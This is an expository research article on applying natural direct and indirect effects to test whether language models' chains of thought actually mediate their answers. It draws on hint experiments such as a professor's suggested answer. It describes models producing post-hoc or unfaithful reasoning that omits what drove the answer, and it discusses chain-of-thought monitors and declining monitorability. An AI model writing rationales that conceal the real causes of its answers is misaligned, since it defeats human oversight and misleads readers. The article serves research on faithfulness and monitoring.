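# Natural Direct and Indirect Effects as a Test of Whether a Model's Stated Reasoning Mediates Its Answers, and the Use of Cross-Fitted Estimation on Model Internals

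## What it means for stated reasoning to mediate an answer

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Researchers have applied it to large language models since about 2020. Many of these models write out reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, or chain for short. Researchers can use mediation analysis to ask how much of a prompt's influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning (the natural indirect effect) and how much goes around it (the natural direct effect).

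Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give an example from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The question asks which culture, once called the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model picks (A) Mississippian, which is correct. When the remark "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" precedes the question, the model switches to (B) Hohokam. In one of the printed chains of reasoning, the model openly weighs the professor's opinion and defers to it. In another, it does not mention the professor. It links the Hohokam to the temple-mound builders, adds that they grew maize and squash, and concludes that B is correct.

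One switched answer could be an accident, since models change answers in about 1% to 5% of cases through randomness or sensitivity to wording. The hints that Chua and Evans studied mostly changed reasoning models' answers in 10% to 30% of cases, so the hints clearly have an effect. But someone who read only the second chain would conclude that the model had made a mistake about archaeology, and would have no reason to suspect that the professor's hint had influenced its answer.

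### How a chain and an answer come about

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces the chain and then the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe it as drawing a chain given the prompt, then drawing an answer given both the prompt and the chain. The prompt stays at the top of the text after the chain is finished, so the professor's remark is still there when the model produces the letter B.

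A model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations. These hold what the model has computed about the text so far, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens. The activations over the prompt may therefore already contain a good deal of information about the answer before the model writes the first word of its chain of thought.

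"Reasoning" can also mean several texts. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the activations, the raw reasoning trace, the summary that a provider may release in place of the trace, and the explanation that a user sees. In a mediation analysis, the chain has to be the raw trace, because the model conditions on that text when it writes the answer. A summary prepared for the user afterwards cannot influence the answer.

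The *treatment*, A, is what the experimenter changes. Here it is the version of the prompt, with A = 0 for the prompt without the hint and A = 1 for the prompt with it. The *outcome*, Y, is what the experimenter measures. For a multiple-choice question, this is usually the probability the model gives to one option, because a hint can raise that probability a lot without changing the model's answer. The *mediator*, M, is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The candidate mediator here is the model's chain of thought. W is the question itself, which is the same in both versions of the prompt.

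A *potential outcome* is the value Y would take under a stated condition, whether or not that condition occurs. The effect of the hint on one question is the difference between two potential outcomes, the probability of B with the hint and the probability of B without it. When a patient either takes a drug or doesn't, we can observe only one of the two outcomes. Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges in Statistics*). The problem is much less severe for a language model, because an experimenter can run the same model on both prompts.

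Mediation calls for a further, stranger condition. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) describes a hypothetical programme that prepares high-school students for college, partly by raising their self-awareness. Isolating that part would require comparing the programme with a version that leaves self-awareness unchanged, but no such version can be observed. In the example of the professor's hint, the equivalent is a model that has the hint in its prompt but a chain of the kind it would have written without the hint. An experimenter can construct this case by pasting text together, which is impossible with a student, but whether the pasted text is a fair stand-in is a hard question.

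We can draw these relationships as a graph, with an arrow wherever one thing may directly influence another. Arrows run from the prompt to the chain, from the chain to the answer, and from the prompt directly to the answer. Arrows also run from the question W to both the chain and the answer. The direct arrow from prompt to answer covers every effect the hint has on the answer other than by changing the words of the chain, and these effects may involve a lot of computation in the activations.

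### Two accounts of the same text

On one account, the hint changes the reasoning the model writes, and that text then determines the answer. The hint's effect should therefore pass almost entirely through the chain. If the prompt contains the hint but the supplied chain was written without it, the model should go back to answering Mississippian, and if the prompt omits the hint but the supplied chain was written under its influence, the model should answer Hohokam.

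On the other account, the hint determines the answer early, somewhere in the activations, and the model then writes a chain that gives a plausible-looking route to it. If so, the hint should affect the answer directly rather than through the chain. With the hint in the prompt, the model should answer Hohokam whichever chain it is given. Without the hint, a chain written under the hint should do little to shift the model toward Hohokam.

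There is good evidence that answers can form early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a simple linear readout to recover a model's final answer from its activations before the chain began. Pushing the activations along the same direction made the model change its answer. When the push was towards a wrong answer, many of the chains had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from those premises. These results are consistent with the second account, but they do not establish which path carries the effect, because a push on the activations can change the chain as well as the answer. An answer decided beforehand could still depend on the chain, if the early commitment steers the text that the model later relies on.

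Researchers can also deliberately train a model to produce after-the-fact reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on prompts that gave the correct answer and asked for "plausible reasoning for this answer". The model learns to write reasoning for an answer it already has. Such a model is useful for checking a test because the researchers know what kind of reasoning they trained it to produce.

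The second Hohokam chain doesn't mention the professor, but that does not decide between the accounts either. The chain falsely states that the Hohokam were the people associated with temple mounds. The hint may have produced this false statement, which then produced the answer, so that the hint acted through the chain without being mentioned in it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises this possibility, with the hint acting as a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences. Or the statement may have had no effect on the answer, and the model would have said B regardless. The text is identical in both cases, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

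Both accounts can be true at once. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues in which models solved a problem by a shortcut and by the step-by-step procedure at the same time, with the two pathways meeting in later layers. That evidence comes from a fairly small model, Llama-2 7B, and may not carry over to larger ones. If it does, the sensible question is how much of an effect takes each path, which is the reason to use mediation analysis.

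### Why it matters for anyone who reads chains

People read chains of thought to find out why a model did something. Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that this is a mistake without independent verification. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of 42 medical papers. They also described cases in which the chain does not seem to match the computation. In one, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts by always putting the correct option in the same position, which drew GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards that position and cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. In another, a model wrote that the hypotenuse of a triangle was 16, then continued with the correct value of 13 without acknowledging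 the error.

The triangle case is the most informative about mediation, because the correct value cannot have come from the written step. The ordering result shows an omission, which is compatible with either path. Barez and colleagues also cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly used features resembling a lookup table but described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The description did not match the computation, but the model gave it only when asked afterward how it had obtained the sum, so it could not have mediated the answer.

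They attribute the mismatches to the model's architecture. A model computes in many places at once, but a chain is a single line of text, so it can follow at most one of several routes to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept much of this but conclude that a chain that leaves out the hint may be incomplete, as any short account of a distributed computation must be, without misrepresenting the part it does report. In their mediation analysis, chains that did not mention the hint still carried some of its effect. The same figures can support either view. Chua and Evans found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of switched answers, against 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart, and considered this promising, while Barez and colleagues pointed to the remaining 41%.

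Part of the disagreement is over the word *faithfulness*, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to be sound, causally relevant to the answer, and complete in disclosing the relevant causes, but it need not match the internal computation one-to-one. They also define a weaker property. A chain is *causal* if changing or removing its steps makes a measurable difference to the answer. A mediation test speaks most directly to this weaker property. If the false sentence about the Hohokam carried the whole effect of the hint, the chain would be causal, but it would still not tell the reader about the professor.

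An imperfect chain of thought may be enough for some purposes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, though they acknowledge that this will miss some of it, as every other known oversight method does. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

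A monitor's success does not prove that the chains of thought it reads are faithful. In a study by Li and colleagues that used hints from authority, a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones on a small set of cases, but a rule based only on the final answer did too. The monitor's success therefore gave no evidence of what the reasoning text contributed.

The balance between the two paths may also be shifting. In May 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged that reading chains and other oversight techniques largely worked, but relied on properties of current systems that might not last. By December its tests of unreleased models indicated that several of these properties were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a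 substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a much larger range of tasks that the model can do without a chain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes gains in reasoning without a chain to better base models and some changes in architecture. A model that can reach the answer without writing anything has more scope to use the direct path, but researchers still have to measure whether it does so when it also writes a chain.

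### Where the method comes from

Mediation analysis goes back to the 1920s, when the geneticist Sewall Wright worked with linear systems of causes, and a 1986 paper by Reuben Baron and David Kenny made it popular in the social sciences. In their method, a researcher fits one regression for the mediator and one for the outcome, then defines the indirect effect as the treatment's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues list the conditions under which this product matches a causal quantity, including that the mediator's effect must not depend on the treatment. That would be a rash assumption for a chain of thought, because a weak argument for the answer "Hohokam" may well count for more when a professor has just endorsed that answer.

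James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and Judea Pearl in 2001, replaced the coefficients with contrasts between potential outcomes, which can be defined without a regression. Pearl coined the name "natural direct effect", but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which applies the idea to sequences of actions by AI agents, credits Robins and Greenland with introducing the concept. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied the method to language models, treating individual neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. Later work such as *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) measures indirect effects by copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Zaman and Srivastava treated the chain of thought itself as the mediator of a hint's effect on the answer.

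The change made in 1992 and 2001 also separated defining an effect from estimating it, which the product of coefficients had combined. Nguyen and colleagues put a step between the two, identification, in which researchers determine whether the available data could reveal the effect even in principle. They choose a regression or a learning algorithm only after that. This order matters a good deal when the mediator is a page of text, because even defining a suitable effect and stating believable assumptions are open problems in that setting, as Cinelli and colleagues observe. A more flexible algorithm may improve the estimate of an effect that has been defined and identified, but it cannot make up for a contrast that addresses the wrong question or for data that could not reveal the effect.

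## Writing the question as direct and indirect effects

Before measuring how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain, a researcher has to decide which two prompts to compare, what to count as the mediator, and how to scale the outcome. These decisions can change the size of the effects and sometimes their sign.

### Prompts, mediators and outcomes

The two prompts should differ only in the feature under study. Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, XML metadata containing the answer, and black squares that marked the correct option in some worked examples and the suggested option in the question. For the black squares, the comparison prompt needs the same worked examples without the squares. Otherwise, the contrast will mix the effect of the hint with the effect of seeing examples. Zaman and Srivastava picked the hinted option at random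 from the options the model had not chosen when it answered without a hint, so their effects describe pressure away from the model's own answer. A hint that agreed with that answer could often raise its probability only slightly, because the probability would already be high.

The mediator can be the whole chain, one step of it, or a feature that the researcher codes from it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) studies single steps. It slightly alters the numbers in the reasoning, cuts the chain short with the words "The final result is", and records whether the model gives the same answer as it did after the full chain. This measures the step's effect on the answer. To measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the step, a researcher would have to replace the step with the version that the other prompt produces. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a structured intermediate result and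 a fixed rule that computes which decision should follow from it. Researchers can then change the intermediate result and see whether the model's decision changes to match. A match before any change is weaker evidence, since the model may have reached the same decision directly from the input.

In the Hohokam example, a coded feature might be whether the chain links the Hohokam to temple mounds. A yes-or-no mediator is much easier to analyse than a page of text, but it changes what "direct" means. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) discusses a job-search workshop that may reduce depression both by raising people's confidence and by helping them find work. If the mediator is re-employment, any benefit of confidence that does not come through a new job counts as direct. Likewise, if the mediator is the claim about temple mounds, the direct effect includes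 any influence the hint has through other changes to the chain. A large direct effect is therefore evidence that the model bypassed its written reasoning only if the mediator is the whole chain.

Researchers can use the log-odds of the hinted option, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probability p, or record only whether the answer flipped. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the log-odds much more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. Zaman and Srivastava also summed the probabilities of the other options to see whether chains worked by promoting the hinted answer or by ruling out the other options.

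### The four cells

Nguyen and colleagues suggest picturing the treatment as two treatments that normally come together but could in principle come apart. Smoking is an example in Nabi and Shpitser (2018), *Fair Inference on Outcomes*: a cigarette delivers smoke and nicotine, while a patch delivers nicotine alone. With a language model, one treatment is the prompt in place when the model answers, and the other is the prompt in place while it writes the chain. Let a stand for the first and b for the second. Then θ(a,b) is the average outcome when the model answers with prompt version a in view, using the chain that version b would have produced. There are four combinations:

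- θ(0,0): the model never sees the hint.
- θ(1,0): the prompt contains the hint, but the chain is one written without it.
- θ(0,1): the prompt has no hint, but the chain is one written under its influence.
- θ(1,1): the model sees the hint throughout.

In the notation of Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), each cell is the average of a nested potential outcome, Y(a, M(b)), where M(b) is the mediator under version b. For a student, M(0) is one definite level of self-awareness, but a model that samples its tokens can write many chains for the same prompt. For the model, M(b) must therefore be a random draw from the chains it would write for that question under version b, and θ averages over both draws and questions. Nguyen and colleagues call effects built on random draws *interventional*. These effects equal the natural effects if the treatment does not change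 any third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Recovering the cells from real runs requires further assumptions.

The *total effect* is θ(1,1) − θ(0,0), the whole change in the outcome when the hint is added. The *natural direct effect*, or NDE, is θ(1,0) − θ(0,0). It is the change when the hint appears in the prompt but the chain stays as it would have been. Nabi and Shpitser find the same comparison in an American court's test for employment discrimination, which asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The *natural indirect effect*, or NIE, is θ(1,1) − θ(1,0), the further change when the chain also responds to the hint. The two always add up to the total effect, because θ(1,0) cancels:

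NDE + NIE = [θ(1,0) − θ(0,0)] + [θ(1,1) − θ(1,0)] = θ(1,1) − θ(0,0).

This requires θ(1,1) to equal the outcome of an ordinary hinted run and θ(0,0) to equal the outcome of an ordinary unhinted run. A researcher can check this by pasting a model's own chain of thought back under the prompt that produced it and seeing whether the answer probabilities stay the same.

A second way to isolate the chain's contribution is to leave the hint out of the prompt and change only the chain. This gives the *pure indirect effect*, θ(0,1) − θ(0,0). It sums to the total effect with the *total direct effect*, θ(1,1) − θ(0,1), but generally not with the NDE. The words "pure" and "total" come from Robins and Greenland. Some published studies, including Zaman and Srivastava's, call the pure indirect effect the NIE, so readers need to check the formula before adding the reported NDE and NIE.

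The *controlled direct effect* instead fixes the mediator at one value m for everyone and compares the two treatments: CDE(m) = E[Y(1,m) − Y(0,m)]. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a city that plans to set every home's water heater to a safe temperature and wants to know whether its programme to prevent childhood injuries will still help. Using the same chain of reasoning for every question makes less sense, since reasoning about the Hohokam doesn't help answer a question about tax law. The string of three dots that Zaman and Srivastava substituted for the chain in a separate test would work as a uniform value. The controlled direct effect would then be the effect of the hint on a model that has no written reasoning to use.

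That effect could differ greatly from the NDE. Suppose the hint raises the probability of its answer by 0.40 when the chain is three dots, but by only 0.20 when the chain is one the model wrote without the hint. In the second case, a good argument for Mississippian in the chain may weaken the hint's effect. Subtracting 0.40 from the total effect would not give an indirect effect, because neither prompt leads the model to write three dots. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a four-way decomposition in which the difference between the two direct effects, here −0.20, is a separate term called the reference interaction. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows that, under an independence assumption, the NDE for each question is an average of controlled direct effects over the chains the model would write without the hint.

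### A worked example

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over many questions, is θ(0,0) = 0.10, θ(1,0) = 0.30, θ(0,1) = 0.40 and θ(1,1) = 0.85.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.85 − 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Natural direct effect | 0.30 − 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0.85 − 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.40 − 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total direct effect | 0.85 − 0.40 | 0.45 |
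| Interaction | 0.85 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the same runs of the same model, the chain mediates 73% of the hint's effect if we divide the NIE by the total effect, but 40% if we use the pure indirect effect as the numerator.

The gap comes from the *interaction*. From a baseline of 0.10, including the hint in the prompt alone adds 0.20, and changing the chain alone adds 0.30. If these effects were additive, the two together would give 0.60. They give 0.85, and the extra 0.25 appears only when the hint is in the prompt and the chain is changed. The NIE includes this 0.25, but the pure indirect effect does not. Steen and Vansteelandt describe Tyler VanderWeele's three-way split, which assigns the 0.25 to neither path: 0.20 direct, 0.30 purely indirect and 0.25 from the interaction.

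In the Hohokam case, the professor's remark and the chain might interact. Under the hint, the model writes that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. If the remark is then missing from the prompt, the model gives that sentence little weight and still tends to answer Mississippian, but when the remark is there, the two support each other and the model switches. In an extreme version, the cells would be 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.85, and the model would follow the hint only when both were present. The NDE and the pure indirect effect would be zero, and the NIE would equal the total effect. An analyst using the NIE could report that the chain mediated everything, while one using the pure indirect effect could report that it mediated nothing, and both would be right about the contrast they used. Removing either the remark or the altered chain would have been enough to stop the switch.

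Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie give a medical example of this pattern, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work against the disease alone, so the direct effect and the (pure) indirect effect are both zero even though the treatment works.

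Nguyen and colleagues recommend choosing between the two decompositions based on what the researcher already assumes. Someone who assumes that the hint acts directly, and wants to know whether it also acts through the chain, should use the NDE and the NIE. Someone who assumes that the hint acts through the chain, and wants to know whether it also acts directly, should use the pure indirect effect and the total direct effect. A researcher who assumes neither should present both decompositions. Most tests of stated reasoning fit this last case, because whether the hint acts directly or through the chain is usually what is in dispute.

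The results also depend on the scale. As ratios, the hint in the prompt multiplies the probability by 3, from 0.10 to 0.30, and the changed chain then multiplies it by about 2.8, from 0.30 to 0.85. Steen and Vansteelandt note that such ratios multiply to give the total, here 8.5. The direct path now looks slightly stronger than the indirect path, although as a difference it was less than half the size. The interaction also changes sign. The changed chain under the original prompt multiplies the probability by 4, so without an interaction the two changes together would multiply it by 12, to an impossible 1.2. The actual factor of 8.5 is smaller, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale.

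On the log-odds scale, the NIE is 66% of the total effect and the pure indirect effect is 46%. We calculated these percentages from the log-odds of the average probabilities. Averaging the log-odds of each question instead would generally give different percentages.

Recording only whether the answer flipped can hide even more. Suppose a single question has two options and these same four probabilities, and the software always picks the more probable option. It picks the hinted answer only in the last cell, so the outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The model now appears to follow the hint only when it has both the remark and the altered chain, although each alone moved the probability a good deal. Researchers can still report flips alongside the probability for readers who care about the final answer.

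### When the two paths oppose each other

The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, which statisticians call *suppression* or inconsistent mediation. Suppose θ(0,0) = 0.10, θ(1,0) = 0.60 and θ(1,1) = 0.35. The total effect is 0.25 and the NDE is 0.50, so the NIE is −0.25. This could happen if the hint directly makes the model much more likely to give the professor's answer, but also leads it to write a chain of reasoning that examines the claim and partly offsets that increase.

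A mediated share is meaningless here. Dividing the NIE by the total effect gives −100%, with a direct share of 200%. Ignoring the minus sign gives 100%, the same share as a chain that carried the entire effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reports a related mistake in its plans, which were fixed in advance, to rank the steps of an AI agent by the absolute size of the mediated effect divided by the total effect. In a constructed case with a total effect of 0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of 0.40, the share was 4/3. The step therefore ranked above one whose influence was entirely mediated, which can score no more than 1.

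The paper's remedy is to compute a share only when the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. The second worked example fails this rule because its direct effect, 0.50, is larger than its total effect, 0.25. When the rule fails, the share is undefined, and the researcher reports how many cases this excluded. Capping a share of 4/3 at 1 would make suppression look like complete mediation. The share is also undefined when the total effect is close to zero, because a small error in the denominator could produce almost any percentage.

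Opposed paths may occur in practice. Zaman and Srivastava found negative pure indirect effects for the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B when the hint came as metadata. Checking each link separately can also give the wrong sign for an indirect effect. In an example from *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the treatment raises the mediator by 1. Raising the mediator by 1 raises the outcome by 1 among untreated people but lowers it by 0.5 among treated people. If half the people receive treatment, the average effect of the mediator is +0.25, so both links look positive. The NIE is −0.5 because it depends on the mediator's effect under treatment.

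It is therefore best to report all four cells, with their uncertainty, before any summary. In the second example, θ(0,1) might be 0.05 or 0.30. If it is 0.05, the hinted chain lowers the probability of the hinted answer under either prompt. If it is 0.30, the same chain raises that probability when the hint is absent and lowers it when the hint is present, which suggests different behaviour. The NDE and the NIE are the same in both cases. Reporting the cells also lets readers see how much the NDE and the NIE depend on θ(1,0). If pasting in a foreign chain artificially lowered that cell by 0.10, the NDE would fall by 0.10 and the NIE would rise by 0.10, so the error would not appear in their sum.

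Individual effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example of eight students for whom a college programme has an average direct effect of +0.5 points, though the individual effects range from −2 to +3. With a language model, researchers can estimate all four cells for each question by repeating the runs, so they can report the spread of effects along with the average.

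### Which questions the average covers

Every cell is an average over some set of questions. The natural choice is all the questions in the test, but studies of hints often narrow the set afterwards. The hint-mention test that Zaman and Srivastava examine scores only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer. Their own mediation analysis uses only chains that did not mention the hint. The hint affects both whether the model switches its answer and whether the chain mentions the hint, so selecting on either one changes what the effects describe.

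This problem also arises in medicine. If a treatment keeps some very frail patients alive, the treated survivors will be frailer on average than the survivors in the control group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that comparing survivors then makes the treatment look worse than it is. An experiment on a language model can avoid this mismatch by running the same questions under both prompts. The result is then a real effect, but only for the questions on which this model responded to this hint in this way.

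The number of questions in that set can differ greatly between models. On ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint switched the answers of the small model gemma-3-4b-it on 1,427 of 2,376 questions, and those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 161. Comparing the two models on their switched answers would cover 60% of the questions for the first and 7% for the second. Selecting on switches also tends to leave out suppression, where the chain's effect opposes the hint's direct effect. In the second worked example, the hint raised the probability of its answer only to 0.35, which may not be enough to change the model's choice, so the selection would often exclude questions like that.

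Chance makes the bias from this selection worse. Suppose a hint has no effect. On a random 5% of runs, with or without the hint, the model writes a chain that favours option B, and it always gives the answer its chain favours. Over all questions, every effect is zero. If a researcher keeps only the questions on which the model answered B with the hint but not without it, all the hinted chains in the sample favour B and none of the unhinted ones do. Reusing those chains to fill the cells gives an NDE of 0 and an NIE of 1, so a useless hint appears to act entirely through the reasoning. Drawing new chains for the same questions would return the effects to zero. Always taking the most probable token, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their main hint tests, removes the randomness of sampling, but an irrelevant change in wording can still change a model's answer.

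Keeping only silent chains removes the runs in which the model openly defers to the professor, where the indirect effect may be large, and those in which it openly rejects the professor's view, where the effect may be negative. The estimate could therefore move in either direction. This selection suited Zaman and Srivastava's question of whether a chain can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it, but it does not give the hint's indirect effect over all the chains the model writes.

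The result also depends on how researchers identify chains that don't acknowledge the hint. For Qwen-3-32B on another science set, OpenbookQA, an AI judge labeled 55 of the 84 chains behind switched answers as not acknowledging the professor's influence. But Zaman and Srivastava had to leave this case out of the mediation analysis because every chain contained words related to the hint. The judge was also unreliable. Checked against human labels, it identified only 31% of the chains that acknowledged a hint.

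The main estimate should therefore cover every question. Researchers who want subgroups can define them by things the hint cannot change, such as the question's subject or the model's confidence in separate runs without the hint. If they want to study switched answers, they can use one set of runs to find the questions where the answer switches and a fresh set to estimate the four cells, and report how many questions they left out.

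## Which identifying assumptions a language model satisfies

Ordinary runs of a model supply two of the four cells, θ(0,0) and θ(1,1). The other two occur only if someone constructs them, so identifying them from ordinary runs requires further assumptions. In studies of people, some of these assumptions are hard to defend and one is practically impossible to check. A language model that a researcher can run satisfies most of them because of how it generates text, as long as the mediator is the complete chain.

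### The standard conditions and the mediation formula

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, sets out the usual conditions. Applied to the hint, they are:

- *No unmeasured confounding.* Apart from the question W, nothing influences both the prompt version and the chain, both the prompt version and the answer, or both the chain and the answer.
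- *The cross-world assumption.* For a given question, the answer that would follow prompt version a and a fixed chain m is statistically independent of the chain that the other version, b, would produce. In symbols, Y(a,m) is independent of M(b) given W.
- *Positivity*, or overlap. For a given question, any chain that can occur under one prompt version can also occur under the other.
- *Consistency.* When a run actually has prompt version a and chain m, its outcome is Y(a,m).

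Judea Pearl showed in 2001 that ordinary runs then determine every cell through the *mediation formula*:

θ(a,b) = E over W of Σ_m p(m | b, W) · E[Y | a, m, W]

For each question, the formula multiplies the average outcome in runs with version a and chain m by the probability of m under version b, then sums over all possible chains. Suppose the model can write only two chains for the temple-mound question, one favouring Mississippian and one favouring Hohokam, and writes the Hohokam chain 10% of the time without the hint. With the hint, it answers Hohokam with probability 0.20 after the Mississippian chain and 0.95 after the Hohokam chain. Then θ(1,0) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275.

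Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give a short proof that shows where each condition matters:

1. Split the average of Y(a, M(b)) by chain. Each chain m contributes the probability that version b produces it, times the average of Y(a,m) among the cases in which version b would have produced it.
2. By the cross-world assumption, those cases are no different from the rest as far as Y(a,m) is concerned, so the average of Y(a,m) over all cases will do.
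3. If there is no confounding, that average equals the average outcome in runs that really had version a and chain m. Positivity guarantees that such runs exist.

### Why studies of people cannot check the cross-world assumption

Checking the cross-world independence assumption directly would require observing a person under one treatment, returning everything to its earlier state, and then observing the same person under the other. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe this as a "crossover trial without carryover effects". It cannot be done for a college programme, for example, because a student cannot be returned to their state before the programme.

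A trial that randomises both the treatment and the mediator, with one arm for each of the four combinations, can reveal ordinary confounding, but Robins and colleagues show that it can miss confounding that exists only across worlds. Statistical tests on recorded data have the same limitation. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) proposes a test of the mediation assumptions but notes that the test cannot detect violations that concern only values nobody observed.

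Andrews and Didelez give a hypothetical example in which knee surgery improves quality of life partly by increasing walking speed. A gene slows walking in people who do not have surgery, but not in those who do, because their joint is now artificial. The same gene worsens scarring, and so lowers quality of life, only in people who have surgery. There is no confounding between walking speed and quality of life in either group, because the gene does not affect walking speed in people who had surgery, and it affects quality of life in the others only by slowing their walking. But the natural direct effect combines the quality of life people would have with surgery and the walking speed they would have without it, and the gene influences both.

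In simulations of this example with a yes-or-no outcome and plausible parameter values, the mediation formula missed the true direct effect by up to 0.04, a relative error of almost 70%. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls cross-world independence the most controversial of the assumptions that rule out confounding, because of concern about errors that no experiment could reveal.

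### Why the complete chain meets the conditions

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a system of causal equations. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far. The sampler, which picks each token, uses these probabilities and random noise that is new at every step and independent of earlier noise.

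The model has no memory apart from the text. The software usually stores activations from earlier tokens to save time, but the model would compute the same values from the same text.

The researcher runs every question under both prompt versions, so the prompt is not confounded with the chain or the answer. The chain under version b depends on the question, on b, and on the noise drawn while the model writes it. Given a chain m under version a, the answer depends on the question, on a, on m, and on noise drawn afterwards. The two sets of noise are independent, so the chain and the answer share no causes other than the question and the prompt.

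The cross-world assumption holds for the same reason. The noise that decides which chain the model would write without the hint does not affect how it answers, with the hint, after reading a given chain. If the outcome is the probability of option B at the point where the model answers, it is a fixed number for each combination of question, prompt and chain, so it is independent of which chain the model would write without the hint.

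This argument requires W to be the exact question. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are obscure, and a researcher classifies each chain as for or against the hinted answer. Without the hint, every chain on an easy question is against that answer, and every chain on an obscure question is for it. With the hint, half the chains on each kind of question are for it. When the hint is in the prompt, the probability of the hinted answer on easy questions is 0.1 after a chain against it and 0.3 after a chain for it. On obscure questions, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. The true θ(1,0) is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.50. A researcher who applied the mediation formula without recording difficulty would average all four probabilities and get 0.425. Difficulty plays the same role as the gene in the knee example, and comparing each question only with itself removes the error.

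On commercial servers, load could be a minor confounder because it could influence both the chain and the answer within one run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, by Ajay Mahale, cites a test in which a model always picked the most probable token, yet 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for 102 tokens and then diverged because the arithmetic varied slightly with server load. Generating the chain and the answer in separate calls at different times makes this shared influence unlikely.

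Positivity is a serious problem for recorded runs. If each of a chain's 300 tokens is 5% less likely under the other prompt, the whole chain is about five million times less likely, so the records will almost certainly not contain it under that prompt. Some samplers also discard improbable tokens, which can make the chain's probability exactly zero. A researcher who can run the model does not need a matching run, because they can draw a chain under version b, paste it under version a, and read off the model's answer. The model returns a probability for any text, so this swap supplies E[Y | a, m, W] directly. Separately, the model may treat pasted text differently from its own, and the lack of overlap is more severe when the mediator is a set of activations.

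The swap requires chains that contain reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava excluded Llama-3-8B-Instruct from their analysis of the black-squares hint because most of its chains were empty or contained only repeated end markers.

### When the mediator leaves something out

The argument fails if M omits anything the model reads between the prompt and the answer. This happens most often when the researcher codes the mediator from the chain of thought, for example as whether the chain links the Hohokam to temple mounds. The hint can also change the rest of the chain, which influences the answer and is related to whether the claim appears. The rest of the chain is then an *intermediate confounder*, a variable that the treatment changes and that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

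Suppose the answer depends only on whether the chain rules out Mississippian, not on the temple-mound claim. If chains that rule out Mississippian usually contain the claim too, recorded runs will show the claim followed by the answer Hohokam. The mediation formula will then give the claim an indirect effect that it does not have.

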